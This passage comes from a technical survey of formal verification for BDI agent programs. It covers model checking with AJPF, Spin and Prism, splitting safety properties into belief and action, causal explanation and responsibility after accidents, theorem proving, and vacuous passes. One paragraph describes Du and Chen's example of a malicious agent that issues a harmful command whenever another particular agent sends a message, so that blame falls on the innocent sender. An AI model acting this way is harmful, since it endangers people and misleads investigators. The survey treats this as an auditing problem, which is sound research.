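Broad models create a different difficulty, because even a good agent may then fail the behavioural requirement. I think this is the better answer to the sceptic. If the pressure sensor can miss dangerous pressure, R will leave the valve open in some run. R, W and T then all fail the requirement that the valve always closes when the pressure is dangerous, so checking it does not help in choosing which controller to install.

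Fisher, Dennis and Webster met this problem with a satellite that has to stay on a particular path. They couldn't prove that it always would, since a broken fuel line might knock it off course, but they could prove that if the satellite notices it has left its path, it will form an intention to return. When they allowed for thruster faults that nobody could fix, they could still prove that eventually the satellite either always believes it is on the path or has informed ground control of a problem. They also learned from a failed proof that if a message asking the satellite to move elsewhere arrived during a recovery, the satellite could end up trying to go to two places at once.

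The sceptic is right about controllers that behave identically to each other in every environment, because their reasons matter only to people who have to explain or change the program. But no model is likely to cover every environment, and the people who have to explain a program after an accident are important.

### Telling a false belief from a wrong goal

Suppose the pressure in a tank has risen and the valve is still open. The controller may not have detected the rise, or it may have detected it and failed to act. The danger is the same either way, but in the first case an engineer should replace the sensor, and in the second a programmer should fix the controller's plan.

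Fisher, Dennis and Webster make the same distinction when they ask whether a dangerous act was accidental or deliberate. They call an agent "innocent" if its beliefs weren't accurate enough, as opposed to an agent that knew about the danger and went ahead. They recommend analysing separately whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and whether those beliefs are accurate. For the valve, this splits the response property in two:

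```
Learning:  □( P(high) → ◇ B(high) )
Acting:    □( B(high) → ◇ A(close) )
```

With independent arrivals, R passes both. W fails "learning" because it never finds out about the pressure. T passes "learning" but fails "acting" because it knows about the pressure but waits for a tick that may never come. W therefore needs a sensor, and T needs a different plan. The original response property couldn't distinguish these faults because W and T both fail it in the same run.

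The split is safe only if somebody checks both halves. W trivially passes the check on acting, because it never believes the pressure is high and so can't ignore that belief. Replacing `□ ¬bad` with a formula about belief has the same weakness. Dennis and colleagues say their new formula means that the agent never believes something bad happens. Taken literally, that is `□ ¬B(bad)`, which an agent with no sensors satisfies. Fisher, Dennis and Webster ask for a separate analysis of the agent's beliefs, but their article covers only its choices.

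They also give a general rule for what an agent may intend. Leaving out the surrounding "always", it is roughly:

```
B(φ → ◇ bad) → ¬I(φ)
```

The agent must not intend φ if it believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad. The property language can't express this directly, because `B` accepts only a plain statement. A programmer would have to add a belief such as `unsafe(relieve)` and check `□( B(unsafe(relieve)) → ¬I(relieve) )`, with a similar formula for every other goal. The proof would show that the agent never intends a goal it has marked as unsafe, but not that it marks the right goals, which depends on other code.

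Real requirements would also need deadlines, because "eventually" is too loose for a tank under pressure. In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Fisher what his group hoped to verify next. One of Fisher's examples was that when somebody asks a robot something, there is at least an 80% probability that the robot will believe the request has been made and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. At the time, his group could verify agents or probabilities but was still working on combining the two.

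### Explaining one run after an accident

An accident investigator has to explain a single run, rather than consider every run as a model checker does. Dennis and colleagues expect some autonomous systems will have to report on accidents and near misses, and they want those reports to describe what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls intention a contested term in artificial intelligence but treats it as fundamental to moral responsibility. In a BDI program, intention at least has a definition that an investigator can apply.

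The investigator also needs a record. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a proposal by Winfield and Jirotka for an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would store the internal states of the part of the robot that makes ethical decisions, so that investigators could find out why the robot decided wrongly. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) drafts a standard for such recorders and suggests that robots could also use the data to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?"

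Archibald, Calder and colleagues point out in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) that BDI agents are easy to log because their programs are declarative. They mention a recorder by Bremner and colleagues that writes readable logs of a robot's beliefs and executed plans for later forensic analysis.

The valve controllers show why the log should include plans as well as beliefs. If W closes the valve at a bad moment, a log of its beliefs will contain `tick` but not `high`, so the investigator can see that W had no information about the pressure. If T closes it, the log will contain both. An investigator who saw `high` just before the valve closed could easily but wrongly conclude that T was responding to the pressure.

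### Having an intention without acting on it

The same confusion can affect a formal check, even one that mentions intentions. Here is another controller, which relieves pressure by opening a vent:

```
+high : true <- !relieve.
+!relieve : true <- open_vent.
+tick : true <- close.
```

Suppose high pressure and the tick arrive together and the interpreter handles the pressure first. The controller believes `high`, comes to intend `relieve` and opens the vent. It then closes the valve because of the tick. It satisfies the response property as well as "belief first" and "intention first". It did intend to relieve the pressure before it closed the valve, but the tick would have made it close the valve even without that intention.

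The property language can express that one thing comes before another, or that two things are true in the same state, but it has no operator for "because". Dennis and colleagues say that one must verify why an agent chose its course of action, but their formulas show only that the agent had a suitable belief or intention at the right time.

Choosing more specific goals helps. R's programmer could add a subgoal called `shut_valve` and require the controller to intend that before it closes the valve. The venting controller would fail, because it never has that goal. But a controller would still pass if it intended to shut the valve because of the pressure and its tick plan then closed the valve first.

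Other definitions make causation part of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, by its definition, an agent that intentionally causes an outcome is an actual cause of that outcome. So an agent can't intentionally cause something that would have happened whatever it did. Under this definition, if a mechanical fail-safe was about to shut the valve anyway, R didn't intentionally cause the valve to be shut. In the property language, `I(relieve)` would still be true, because it depends only on R's goals and chosen plan.

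### Tracing an action to its intention

An interpreter built with Dennis and colleagues' toolkit has much of the missing information, because it stores each step of an intention in a row with the event that added it. The row containing `close` has the event `+!relieve` when R closes the valve and `+tick` when the venting controller does. A tool could use this to support formulas of the form "the agent did `f` in pursuit of `g`", but the published property language has no such formula.

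Until it does, a programmer can get a similar effect by renaming actions. For example, every plan that closes the valve because of the pressure can call `close(pressure)`, and every plan that closes it because of the timer can call `close(timer)`, with the same effect on the valve. The formula `□ ¬A(close(timer))` then catches W, T and the venting controller, even if high pressure and the tick always arrive together. It also passes the good controller with a single plan, which "intention first" wrongly rejected. The check is reliable only if the labels give the correct reason for each action.

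Archibald and colleagues also treat one action in two different plans as two actions when they estimate how far a drone has got with a task. They fix a gap in CAN, a BDI language whose original rules discard a finished intention without recording whether it succeeded or failed. Their version gives each outside event an identifier that links it to the resulting intention, and a status of pending, active, success or failure. They modelled a delivery drone in 44 states and proved that an event is eventually marked as a success if its intention is completed, and as a failure if its intention gets stuck. They wanted people working alongside the drone to be able to follow its tasks, but an investigator could also use the identifiers to work out which event led to which intention.

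A complete trace may be too long to be a useful explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a method for generating shorter ones by answering questions of the form "Why did you do this instead of that?" The method uses the tree of goals and plans and the actions the agent took to find three kinds of reason: the goals above the action in the tree, the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's preferences among the remaining options.

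In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that Ann, who has better coffee in her office, wasn't there, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. The answer to the contrastive question, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", contains only two reasons, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one. Winikoff compared the two kinds of answer on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew.

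He also tested the explanations on people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Among the 104 participants whose responses he kept, those who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. These results are a problem for a company that wants explanations to reassure its customers, but much less of a problem for an accident investigator.

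Winikoff's method would avoid the mistake about T, because no condition above `close` in T's tree contains `high`. But it finds reasons by examining the tree and the record of the run, and doesn't test what would have happened without those reasons.

### Removing a belief and running the program again

A direct way to test whether a belief made a difference is to remove it and run the program again. The experimenter returns to the state just before R adopted its goal, deletes `high`, and blocks the pressure sensor, because the percept persists and the next update would otherwise restore the belief. Everything else stays the same. In the rerun, R leaves the valve open. T and the venting controller still close it when the tick comes, so the belief made a difference only to R.

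The property language can't express this test, because its temporal formulas apply to one run at a time and the test compares two runs. A model checker could still be a convenient tool for the test, since it can already return to an earlier state and try a different path.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose a related test for actions that an agent refuses to take. In their example, a nuclear inspector asks a rover why it can't go to a waypoint. The rover's agent does a "dry-run" of the instruction, finds what blocks the plan, and answers that the waypoint is too close to a drum of radioactive waste. They had not built the system and expected the agent's reasoning cycle would need changes to support it.

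Removing a belief can also give the wrong answer. Suppose R has the tick plan as a backup. The pressure rises, R closes the valve to relieve it, and the tick arrives later. If the experimenter removes `high` and runs the program again, R closes the valve when the tick arrives instead. The valve ends up closed either way, so the test suggests that the belief wasn't a cause, even though R acted on it in the first run.

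*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) explains that this problem, called preemption, defeats the simple definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this by holding selected parts of the situation fixed during the comparison. In the original run, the backup plan didn't close the valve. If the experimenter keeps that fact fixed and removes the belief `high`, the valve stays open, so the belief counts as a cause.

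Khan applies causal analysis to goals as well as actions, which is useful when one agent acts because of another. In his example, a drone intends to fly through a location where there is a thunderstorm that the mission controller knows about but the drone does not. In his framework, a message that changes the drone's goals can be a cause of what the drone does next. To keep the example simple, he assumes that agents always respect the controller's requests.

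### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Du and Chen (2026) combine tracing with rerunning to assign responsibility for accidents. They designed their system, *Audita*, for language models that command fleets of robots, and it examines the messages agents send one another rather than the beliefs inside each agent. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events so that people can trace what happened. Ordinary debugging logs are poor evidence, however, because they don't establish who wrote an entry or whether any are missing. In Audita, each agent signs its messages and lists in each one the earlier messages it is responding to and the effect it is trying to produce.

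After an accident, Audita first sets aside commands whose effects never contributed to the outcome. This deals with preempted commands, such as a backup order that arrived when the valve was already shut. It then looks for minimal sets of commands whose removal would have prevented the accident, if necessary holding some other facts fixed. Each such set receives a grade:

```
responsibility = 1 / (commands removed + facts held fixed)
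```

If removing one command would have prevented the outcome, its sender's responsibility is 1. If two supervisors both ordered the valve shut and either order would have been enough, preventing the outcome means removing both orders, so each supervisor's responsibility is 1/2. These numbers are degrees of responsibility, not shares, so they needn't add up to 1. Audita reruns the events to confirm each cause before reporting it. If the system can't be replayed exactly, Audita reruns the events repeatedly and gives a statistical result.

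Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving mathematics problems, where its errors in assigning responsibility were about a third as large as those of the standard method. They also built a set of test cases based on public records of robot accidents. Audita exactly identified the responsibility they had built into these cases, and it blamed nobody for genuine accidents, whereas the judges they compared it with always blamed someone.

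Even a correct rerun doesn't show who was at fault. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful command whenever another particular agent has sent a message, and otherwise behaves well. Removing the message prevents the harm, so the innocent agent that sent it gets a responsibility of 1. Audita therefore separates causal involvement from culpability, which also requires that the agent broke a duty recorded in advance.

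For a BDI agent, such a duty could be an already verified property, for example that the controller never closes the valve before it believes the pressure is high. Suppose a controller passed that check before installation, but the record of an accident shows that it closed the valve without that belief. If the record and the check are both sound, either something happened that the environment model left out, or the plant was running a different program or interpreter from the one the team checked.

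## Running the check on an agent program

A model checker's result applies to one program, running on one interpreter, with one model of the environment. To get such a result for an agent program, a team goes through six steps:

1. Fix the meaning of the agent language by building an interpreter from its operational semantics.
2. Load the agents' code, along with a model of their environment.
3. Negate the property.
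4. Turn the negated property into an automaton, a small machine that follows a run and keeps track of whether the run could still violate the property.
5. Explore the program and the automaton together.
6. If the search finds a violating run, read it to find out what went wrong.

The first step is needed only once for each language. Software can do steps 3 to 5 automatically, so users spend most of their effort building the environment model, specifying the property and interpreting the counterexample.

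### Preparing the language and the program

The best-documented tools for this are built on Java PathFinder (JPF), an open-source model checker for Java programs. JPF runs a program on its own virtual machine, the software that carries out compiled Java instructions. This machine can save the program's state and return to it. When either of two threads could run next, JPF tries one order, goes back, and tries the other. Without extensions, it looks for deadlocks, failed assertions and unhandled exceptions.

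JPF has no built-in way to represent beliefs or goals, and its open-source version doesn't check temporal logic properties. Dennis and colleagues added these capabilities with two pieces of software. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), the toolkit mentioned earlier for writing interpreters, stores beliefs, plans and intentions in a standard form. Agent JPF (AJPF) extends JPF with the property language and code that controls when the checker examines the agents.

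In AIL, each rule of a language's operational semantics is a Java class with two main methods, one that tests whether the rule applies to the agent's current state and one that changes that state. A language designer arranges these rules into the stages of a reasoning cycle. AIL originally came with a fixed set of rules, but these didn't suit the reasoning cycles of some languages, so the team broke them down into smaller operations that designers can combine. With that version, an interpreter for a simple language called SAAPL took about a week to write and debug, and one for GOAL took about two weeks.

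After that, a user can give AJPF the original agent code. A parser converts the code into AIL's data structures. A controller then gives each agent its own thread, which alternates between running one reasoning cycle and checking the property. The controller doesn't depend on how each agent reasons, so agents written in different languages can run in the same check.

A language without an AIL interpreter can still use AJPF if someone writes the Java methods that report what its agents believe, want and intend. Dennis and colleagues suggest this could work for JACK, an industrial platform, but they expect even small JACK programs might be too slow to check completely. JACK's code lacks the features AIL uses to keep the number of states down.

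### From a property to an automaton

Take the requirement that whenever a start signal arrives, room 1 is clean then or later:

```
Property:   □( signal → ◇ clean(room1) )
Negation:   ◇( signal ∧ □ ¬clean(room1) )
```

The negation describes a bad run, in which the signal arrives at some point and room 1 is never clean from then on. An automaton for recognizing such runs needs only two states, which can be called `watching` and `suspicious`:

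| Current state | What is true in the program | Possible next state |
|---|---|---|
| `watching` | anything | `watching` |
| `watching` | the signal arrives and room 1 is dirty | `suspicious` |
| `suspicious` | room 1 is dirty | `suspicious` |
| `suspicious` | room 1 is clean | none |

When the signal arrives and the room is dirty, the automaton can either move to `suspicious`, which represents the case where nobody ever cleans the room after this signal, or stay in `watching` for a later signal. The checker has to follow both possibilities. If the robot then cleans the room, the checker discards the `suspicious` one.

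A run is bad if the automaton can stay in `suspicious` forever. The machine is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if it can visit an accepting state, here `suspicious`, infinitely many times.

For a simpler property such as `◇ clean(room1)`, the automaton has only one state, and a run that stays in it forever violates the property. Once room 1 is clean, the automaton has no possible next state, so nothing later can make the run a violation, and the checker can abandon that branch of the search.

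### Searching the program and the automaton together

At each point in the search, the checker has both a program state and an automaton state. AJPF runs the automaton inside JPF's virtual machine, next to the agents, so JPF saves and restores both states together. Bordini and colleagues describe this combination as the product of the program and the automaton.

Suppose the cleaning robot has received the signal but is driving back and forth between two corridors. The search reaches the pair (corridor A, `suspicious`), then (corridor B, `suspicious`), then (corridor A, `suspicious`) again. If the rest of the program state is also the same, the robot could repeat this loop forever, so the checker has found a counterexample. A loop from (corridor A, `watching`) back to the same pair would not be a counterexample, because the automaton can stay in `watching` through any run, including one in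 which the robot cleans the room after every signal.

When a run ends without looping, AJPF checks whether the automaton is in an accepting state. Nothing more will happen in that run, so if the room is dirty at the end, it stays dirty.

The search depends on recognizing states it has visited before. A programmer could easily prevent this by accident, for example by adding a variable that counts reasoning cycles. The robot's second visit to corridor A would then have a different count from its first, so the checker would treat it as a new state and keep searching. JPF lets programmers mark such variables so that it ignores them when comparing states. Ignoring a counter is safe if it only collects statistics, but not if one of the agent's plans uses it.

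### Reading the counterexample

JPF reports all the steps that lead to an error. For an "eventually" property, the important part is often the loop at the end, where the agent fails to make progress. The user then determines whether the fault is in the agents' program, the requirement or the environment model.

The garbage robot program had one error of each kind. As described earlier, the collecting robot had a plan with an empty guard, and one requirement was wrong. Bordini and colleagues also report an early mistake in the action that moves the collecting robot to the next square of its search. The action failed to skip the incinerator's square, and the robot behaved inconsistently whenever it passed through. This had to be fixed in the code for the action, since rewriting the robot's plans might only have hidden the problem.

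When a run violates the requirement, a useful first test is whether that run could happen in reality. If it couldn't, the environment model is too permissive and the agents may be fine. If it could, the requirement needs changing if the agents did what a sensible person would want, and the program needs changing if they didn't.

### What AJPF gains by recording fewer states

In 2008, Bordini and colleagues measured how much their changes to JPF helped. They checked that a single agent with the goal of picking up a block eventually does so. They ran the check once with unoptimized JPF and once with AJPF, on the same machine.

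| | JPF | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 min 3 s | 4 s |
| States visited | 11,080 | 11 |
| Times the search backtracked | 22,223 | 34 |
| Java instructions carried out | 235.6 million | 1.05 million |
| Maximum memory | 59 MB | 26 MB |

Bordini and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 150 times, but these times give a speed-up of about 106. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even an AJPF time of 3.5 seconds would give only about 121.

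Even a single agent involves two threads, one for the agent and one for its environment. Unoptimized JPF can switch between them in the middle of a reasoning cycle, after low-level steps that have nothing to do with the agent's decisions. AJPF wraps much of this work in atomic sections, stretches of code during which JPF neither switches threads nor saves a state to backtrack to. AJPF records a state only when an agent has finished a reasoning cycle. Putting the agents' start-up code in an atomic section typically reduces verification time by 30% to 40%, because JPF would otherwise repeat that code many times as it backtracked.

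Both runs checked the same agent program, built from Java objects, and differed in how often the checker recorded a state. The test therefore doesn't show that agents are easier to check than objects. A team could speed up the checking of an ordinary Java program in the same way if it knew which stretches of code it could safely treat as single steps. An agent language makes this easier because the reasoning cycle provides a natural point at which to record a state, and the same choice works for every program in the language. However, the checker can miss changes within a cycle, as when the robot briefly believes its arm is neither empty nor busy.

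### How long larger checks take

Dennis and colleagues tried AJPF on several small systems, including auctions and a simple version of the Contract Net, a standard protocol in which a manager looks for other agents to carry out tasks. In one auction, an agent that would lose on its own persuades another to combine their bids. The number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the team stopped at six agents for the Contract Net and five for the auctions.

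The property also affects the size of the search. These are the results for a single task in the Contract Net, where `ag1` is the manager, `ag2` and `ag3` are possible contractors, and `g` is the task:

| Property | States |
|---|---|
| `◇( G(ag2, g) ∨ G(ag3, g) )` | 79 |
| `◇ P(g)` | 106 |
| `◇ B(ag1, g)` | 152 |
| `□( G(ag2, g) → ◇ A(ag2, g) )` | 281 |

The number in the top row is probably low because the checker can abandon a branch as soon as either contractor adopts the goal. It has to follow each run further to check that the manager eventually believes the task is done. The property in the bottom row needs the most states because its automaton has to allow for a new violation starting at any moment.

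The garbage robots allow a comparison of tools on one property, that the collecting robot eventually intends to continue its search and believes that it is checking squares. In 2006, Bordini and colleagues translated the robots' AgentSpeak code twice, once for JPF and once for Spin, a fast model checker with its own modelling language. Dennis and colleagues later rewrote the robots in another BDI language, Gwendolen, and checked the same property with AJPF.

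| Checker | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds | about 5,000 |
| JPF | 236,946 | 18 h 49 min | about 3.5 |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | about 0.7 |

AJPF recorded a tenth as many states as JPF but still took about half as long. Each of its steps covers a whole reasoning cycle, and JPF's slow virtual machine still has to carry out every instruction in that cycle. Recording fewer states therefore saves less time than one might expect from the block test. JPF also changed in the years between the JPF and AJPF runs, so the comparison is only approximate. The gap between AJPF and Spin, a factor of nearly 500, is much too large for those changes to explain.

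The environment can affect running time even more than the choice of checker does. With the garbage in two fixed places instead of random ones, Spin took 5 seconds and JPF took 77. Random placement multiplied Spin's time by about 13 and JPF's by nearly 900. A team whose check is too slow should first find out which of the environment's choices affect the property.

### Translating the program for Spin

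Spin's speed makes translation attractive, but its modelling language, Promela, is poorly suited to agents. Promela has no strings, so the translator replaces every name in the agent program with a number. The translator also stores the belief base, the waiting events and the mailbox in channels, which Promela provides for passing messages between processes.

The user has to set a maximum size for each of these structures, such as how many beliefs an agent can have at once, how many events can be waiting, and how many plans it can be carrying out. If an agent exceeds the limit on plans, an assertion fails and Spin stops. The limit may be too low, or the agent may be adopting plans faster than it finishes them, which is useful to know. The failed assertion doesn't mean that the agent has violated the requirement being checked.

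The translation also accepts only a restricted form of AgentSpeak. It allows a belief such as `dirty(room1)` but not one with a nested structure, such as `dirty(room(1, east))`. Support for handling plan failure was still future work in 2006, so the translation doesn't suit programs that rely on it.

The version for JPF drops most of the size limits, because Java's data structures can grow as needed. Without those limits, the user has to make sure the structures don't grow indefinitely, or the search may never finish. In principle, this version can also check a system that combines AgentSpeak with ordinary Java code.

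Bordini and colleagues also developed slicing, which removes parts of the program that can't affect the property before translating the rest. If the robot has plans for playing a tune when its battery is full, those plans may be unnecessary for checking whether it cleans room 1. Unlike simplifying the environment by hand, slicing doesn't change whether the property holds.

### Building the model once

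AJPF explores the program again for every property. A team with many properties to check may prefer to build a model of the program's states once and give it to a faster checker. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) describes earlier work that exports models from AJPF to Spin and to Prism, a checker that can also handle probabilities. Prism was clearly the fastest of the three in those experiments, but the largest example had only 408 states.

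Other researchers built a checker for GOAL directly around the language's interpreter. It was faster than AJPF on a blocks world, a standard puzzle about moving blocks. However, they tried it only on single agents, and it had no way to reduce the number of states.

Yang and Holvoet's method is for vGOAL, an extension of GOAL designed for specifying safe decisions. Their software runs the vGOAL decision process from the initial state, records every possible next state, and repeats this until no new states appear. It then converts the result into input for two established checkers, NuSMV and Storm. The Storm input includes the probability that each action succeeds.

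The test used three mobile robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations in a warehouse to a drop-off station. A fourth agent manages the locations so that the robots don't collide. The requirements were that the robots always have a safe battery level and are always in a safe place. The table shows some of the run times on a 2020 laptop.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Building the model | Checking with NuSMV | Checking with Storm |
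|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 s | 2 s | 7 s |
| 2, all from the same station | 8,484 | 18 min | 28 s | 62 s |
| 2, one from each station | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 4 min | 6 min |
| 3, from both stations | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min | 36 min |

Almost all the time goes into building the model, so a faster checker would hardly help with a single property. Once the model exists, checking each further property takes relatively little time. Between the top and bottom rows, the number of states grows by a factor of about 25 and the building time by a factor of about 277.

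Yang and Holvoet offer a quicker way to search for errors when robots have long lists of deliveries. The method removes repeated goals from each robot's list and checks that robot alone. It then checks the robots together with one goal each, for every combination of goals. Three robots with two possible goals each have only eight combinations. Any error the method finds is real, but finding none doesn't prove the full system is safe, because a problem might arise only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first.

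They also prove that the generated model is equivalent to the vGOAL specification. This addresses the common worry that translation might change what a program can do, in which case even a perfect check of the model would reveal little about the program. However, their method gets each new state from the existing vGOAL interpreter, and the proof assumes that this interpreter follows the definition of the language. The proof therefore covers the method for building the model, but not the interpreter's code.

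### Proving the property instead of searching

A model checker needs a finite number of states, while a proof can cover a belief base of any size. The simplest approach extends the contracts used for ordinary methods. Alechina and Logan's proof about the vacuum-cleaning agent does this in dynamic logic, the kind of logic behind KeY's formulas, with the agent's beliefs and goals replacing a method's data.

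Jensen uses a similar notation, the Hoare triple, for GOAL. A triple consists of a condition, an action, and what is true after the action. For a robot going from its starting place `r0` to room `r1`, the triple is roughly:

```
{ B( in(r0) ∧ ¬in(r1) ) }   goTo(r1)   { B( in(r1) ∧ ¬in(r0) ) }
```

If the robot believes it is in `r0` and not in `r1`, then after going to `r1` it believes it is in `r1` and not in `r0`. The triple applies only when the program allows the action, which in Jensen's example requires that the robot wants a red block, isn't holding anything, believes there is a red block in `r1`, and isn't already in a room with one.

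To prove that the robot eventually collects the block, Jensen divides the task into stages and proves that each leads to the next. For a stage that starts with φ and should end with ψ, he has to prove two things:

- Whatever action the robot takes, either φ is still true afterwards or ψ has become true.
- At least one action makes ψ true.

The robot can therefore leave the stage only by completing it, and it has an action that does so. Jensen also wrote the program so that no two decision rules apply at once, which keeps the proof from branching.

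Much of this work is mechanical, and Jensen describes how to derive the triples from GOAL code. Perception is harder to handle. In GOAL, the definition of `goTo` doesn't include its effect, because the agent is supposed to learn its location through perception. The proof requires the effect in advance, so the programmer has to mark which perception code belongs to which action. Besides the assumptions described earlier, the method requires every action to be instantaneous, which rules out a robot that might change its decision halfway to the room.

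Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean check each step of a proof and can fill in some of the steps. Mendez and Kampik connect Lean to ordinary software through a language called Soda, translating the same Soda code into Scala to run it and into Lean to prove things about it. Their example is a market in which a trusted mediator transfers items and money between agents. They prove that changing an item in a list leaves the list the same length, which is a step towards showing that a sale never creates or destroys an item.

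Programs that are easy to prove things about aren't always good to run. In this example, the simplest definition of a list's length made the proof easy, but running it on a list of 10,000 elements would typically crash the program. Mendez and Kampik therefore wrote a more efficient definition and proved that the two always give the same answer. The finished market handled around 4,000 transactions per second in the larger tests, so the proofs don't have to make the software slow.

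The proofs concern the mediator's data, not how an agent decides to buy or sell. Mendez and Kampik leave agents' reasoning cycles for later work. Lean also can't verify the Java libraries that the running program uses. Mendez and Kampik state that the translation into Scala is sound, but the Lean proofs don't cover it.

In a later project, *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mendez and Brännström (2026) use Soda for something closer to testing. They check a given sequence of states and actions against a set of rules. A rule might require that a certain condition triggers an action, or that two actions never happen at the same time. The check always finishes because the sequence is finite, but it covers only that sequence, so a pass doesn't show that the program's other runs follow the rules. This makes it suitable for checking a log after an accident, but not for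 showing that an accident can't happen.

### Choosing a method

Model checking has been the usual choice for verifying multi-agent systems. Jensen cites a 2020 review by Calegari and colleagues as evidence that it was still the main practical tool, and Mendez and Kampik wrote in 2025 that most research concentrates on it. It is probably preferred more for convenience than for strength, since a model checker needs much less guidance than a proof does and produces a counterexample when the property fails.

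| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | Runs the agent program itself | Very slow | The decision-making part is small and its language has an AIL interpreter |
| AgentSpeak translated for Spin | Very fast | Size limits and a restricted language | The program is plain AgentSpeak with little data |
| AgentSpeak translated for JPF | Few size limits | Slow | The system includes Java code that affects the property |
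| Model exported to Prism, NuSMV or Storm | Further properties are cheap; Prism and Storm handle probabilities | Building the model can take hours | There are many requirements, or actions fail at known rates |
| Theorem proving | Can cover unlimited data | Needs human guidance and strong assumptions | The property has to hold for any number of items or rooms |
| Checking recorded sequences | Always finishes | Covers only those sequences | Somebody needs to examine a log |

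A team could also combine these methods, using AJPF to check the robot's decisions and Lean to verify the code that keeps its list of rooms. It would then have to make sure that what it proved about the list matches what it assumed in the model. If the proof covers only lists without duplicates but the model lets the same room appear twice, the proof doesn't apply to every list the model allows.

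It makes sense to start a new project by checking the smallest version that could go wrong, such as one robot, two rooms and one signal. If this check takes hours, the method can't handle the full system. If it takes seconds, the team can add rooms and agents one at a time and see how fast the number of states grows.

### When the check goes wrong

A check can fail to give a useful answer in several ways, and only some of them produce an error message.

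**The search runs out of time or memory.** This is the easiest problem to notice because the checker stops without finishing. An unfinished search does not prove the property, however many states it explored, but any counterexample it found still refutes it. If the number of states keeps climbing in a program that ought to repeat itself, a likely cause is a counter or a growing list that makes every state look new. Otherwise, the remedies are to simplify the environment, remove irrelevant plans, or check fewer agents.

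The interpreter can depart from the language definition without the checker's output showing it. Its designer can get a rule wrong or make a choice that the definition leaves open. For example, when several plans apply, AIL takes the first one on the list by default. The original definition of GOAL doesn't specify which action the agent should choose when several are possible. If the checker's interpreter always picks the first and the robot's interpreter picks at random, the robot has runs that the checker never explored, and one of them could contain a violation.

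A team can look for such differences by running the same small programs on both interpreters. Programs in which two plans apply at once, or a belief changes mid-plan, are the most likely to expose them. The team should also replay each counterexample on the interpreter it intends to use. If the program can't reproduce the run there, the interpreters may differ, although the environment model could also be responsible.

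A property can hold only because its condition never arises, in which case logicians say it holds vacuously. For example, if the environment model never sends the signal, the checker will report that `□( signal → ◇ clean(room1) )` holds, even for a robot that does nothing. The result looks the same as a real pass, although the search may finish unusually fast.

To detect this, the team can check that the condition never holds, here `□ ¬signal`, and expect that check to fail with a counterexample in which the signal arrives. If `□ ¬signal` passes, the signal never arrives in the model, so the original check did not test the program's response to it. The team can also deliberately break the program, for instance by deleting the plan for cleaning, and confirm that the original property now fails.

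The Contract Net properties include a similar safeguard. If contractor `ag2` never adopts the task, the property that it eventually acts on the task holds vacuously. Dennis and colleagues also checked that at least one of `ag2` and `ag3` eventually adopts the task. This rules out a system in which neither does, but `ag3` could still adopt it every time. To be sure that the property tests `ag2`, the team would have to check `□ ¬G(ag2, g)` and find that it fails.

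Recorded sequences have the same problem. Mendez and Brännström call a rule "passive" if its condition isn't met, and count every step as valid for a passive rule. Their more detailed output lists the step and the rule alongside each result, so a user can work out which rules never applied.

A condition can also be false for only part of a run. Yang and Holvoet wanted to check that their robots can finish without any errors, and wrote this in two logics, one for NuSMV and one for Storm:

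```
NuSMV:   EG( no_error → EF finished )
Storm:   P>0 [ no_error U (no_error ∧ finished) ]
```

In the NuSMV formula, `EG` means "throughout some run" and `EF` means "in some possible future". The formula is true if there is a run in which the robots could still finish whenever there is no error. The Storm formula requires a nonzero chance of finishing without any errors. The two are not equivalent, although Yang and Holvoet treat them as if they were. If a robot can finish only by going through a docking error and recovering from it, the NuSMV formula is true, because it applies only to error-free states and the robot can finish from all of them. The Storm formula is false, because every run that finishes includes an error. A check that used only NuSMV would therefore pass a robot that never completes a delivery without an error.

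## Checking agents together with other agents and their environment

Dennis and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a detailed environment model contains many assumptions about the world, buried in code where the people relying on the result may never see them. Their method assumes as little as possible during the check and adds assumptions afterwards as written formulas. It has five steps:

1. Program the agent and list the inputs it can receive and the outputs it can produce.
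2. Model check the agent against every combination of those inputs, including unrealistic ones.
3. Write any assumptions about the world as formulas, and use them to deduce further properties.
4. Go back to step 1 if the agent changes, or to step 3 if the team learns more about the world.
5. If there are several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

Dennis gives a small example of step 2 in a later keynote paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. A robot has one plan to stop when it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path when it believes there is a path. The two percepts give four combinations to try. If the path-following plan takes priority, the robot behaves correctly in three of them but drives on in the fourth, when it detects both a path and an obstacle. Dennis reports that the approach typically finds errors like this,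 where the programmer didn't allow for several things happening at once.

### Finding a person in the rubble

The search-and-rescue robot described earlier explores a grid of three squares by three. Using AJPF, Dennis and colleagues proved that if it never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has been in each of the nine squares:

```
(□ ¬B(searcher, human)) → ( ◇B(searcher, at(0,0)) ∧ ... ∧ ◇B(searcher, at(2,2)) )
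```

This concerns only the robot's beliefs. To show that it will really find the person, the team added three assumptions:

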